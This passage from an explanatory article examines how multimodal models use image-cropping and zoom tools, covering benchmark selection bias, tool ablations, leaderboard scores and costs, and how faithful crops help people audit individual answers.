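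The choice of tasks also put o3 at a disadvantage. While writing the benchmark, the contributors tried each task on o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it only if at least two of the three models failed it. This lowers the scores of those models relative to GPT-5, which was not used to filter tasks.

Guo, Tyagi and colleagues also tested three models without tools. GPT-5's pass rate fell by 11% to 14% when they removed the image tool, removed all tools or used a weaker system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.7% better without any tools. They suggest that GPT-5's training emphasised tools more, while Gemini had stronger built-in vision and lost accuracy through unnecessary calls.

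It is unclear whether these changes are percentage points or proportions of the original score. For Gemini, an increase of 2.7 points would be about 32 more tasks, while a proportional increase of 2.7% would be about four, which could easily be chance. Either way, the test removed web search and the calculator along with the image tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini's crops.

Guo, Tyagi and colleagues attribute most failures to visual perception, from 72% for GPT-5 to 82% for Claude Opus 4.1. That category includes overlooking the right part of an image and misreading it, so we can't tell from it whether the crops were wrong.

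### Newer proprietary models

Scores on VisualToolBench have since risen a good deal. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 44.8%, GPT-5.4 at 29.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 27.5%. The models had tools in all of these tests, so the scores don't show whether they improved at using tools or only at visual perception.

Claude's results on Chartography, the chart benchmark that Yasser and Abrams used, show why that distinction matters. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 needed a zoom tool to reach 73%, and the tool raised the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 from 13% to 44%. Within months, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported a score of 73.4% for the newer model without tools.

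The two tests may have used different prompts or grading, and with 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about nine points. Anthropic's table doesn't show how much a zoom tool would improve Fable 5.2's score. Still, a model may not need crops on a benchmark where its predecessor did.

The zoom tool raised the average cost of a Chartography question from $0.08 to $0.95 for Fable 5 and from $0.02 to $0.64 for Sonnet 5. That may be worth paying for accuracy gains of 44 and 31 points, but the cost matters more when the gain is small. Wang and colleagues point out that models often use many more tokens and gain little or nothing over direct answering.

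A crop tool also helped the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising its VisualNeedle score by 40 points. The leaderboard does not list GPT-5.4's scores both with and without its image tool, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed to its 29.2%.

### What outsiders can test

How much an outsider can learn about a proprietary model's crops depends mainly on who runs the tool. In Yasser and Abrams's set-up, the developer runs it and can save each crop, give it to a judge, or replace it with an irrelevant one, such as a patch of grass. This allows most of the tests that researchers have run on open models. Chen and colleagues' black-image test of Gemini used the same kind of set-up.

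When a company runs the cropping tool inside its own product and shows only the answer, outsiders can't check whether a crop contained the right object or replace the crop to see if the answer changes. If the product lets users turn the tool off, outsiders can still compare accuracy with and without it, though that doesn't isolate the effect of the crops.

VEG requires token probabilities, so a developer who controls the tool still can't compute it directly if the company hides them. The developer could instead estimate the probability of each answer by replaying the conversation many times with a real or irrelevant crop and asking for an immediate answer. About 50 answers in each condition would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but detecting a difference of one point near 50%, the size of Wang and colleagues' threshold, would take about 20,000. If the company also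 hides the model's reasoning, the replay may leave out parts of it that influenced the original answer.

### Why faithful crops matter to a person checking

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, so a person who has to check an individual answer needs other evidence, which a crop can supply. Liu and colleagues argue that, particularly in high-stakes uses, a correct answer is not enough if nobody can audit the reasoning behind it. In one VisualToolBench task that Scale describes, the model has to judge whether a surgeon has placed an instrument correctly during a chest operation. A doctor would want to see what the model had looked at before relying on its answer.

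Kanade and Ganu (2026) point out in *Do You See Me* that models sometimes answer correctly while misinterpreting crucial parts of an image. These mistakes can matter later, but the answers still count as successes in the score. Someone who looks at the crop may notice the problem.

DeepEyes and CodeV each gave about 162 correct answers on V*, but CodeV's better crops could make its answers easier to check. A person checking CodeV's correct answers would find a relevant crop for about 130 and have to search the full photograph for the other 32. With DeepEyes, they would have to do this for 67. The actual reduction in searches would be smaller, because Hou and colleagues' judge is lenient.

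For someone checking an answer, what the crop shows matters more than whether the model used it. A crop that clearly shows the dog by the fountain in a blue collar confirms the answer "blue" even if the model had already read the colour from the full photograph. Whether the model used the crop matters more to someone who wants to predict when the model will fail. If the answer never depended on the crop, a record of good crops is little evidence of how the model will do on an object too small to see without one.

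Crops can also make a wrong answer more convincing. If the model enlarges a different dog and answers "red", the crop and the answer agree, and a person who sees only those two things will probably approve. Showing where the crop came from in the original photograph would help prevent this. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge whether crops supported the answers and were sufficient for them, but not whether seeing the crops helped people catch a model's mistakes. An experiment could test that by giving people the same mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the crops, and counting how many wrong ones they accept.
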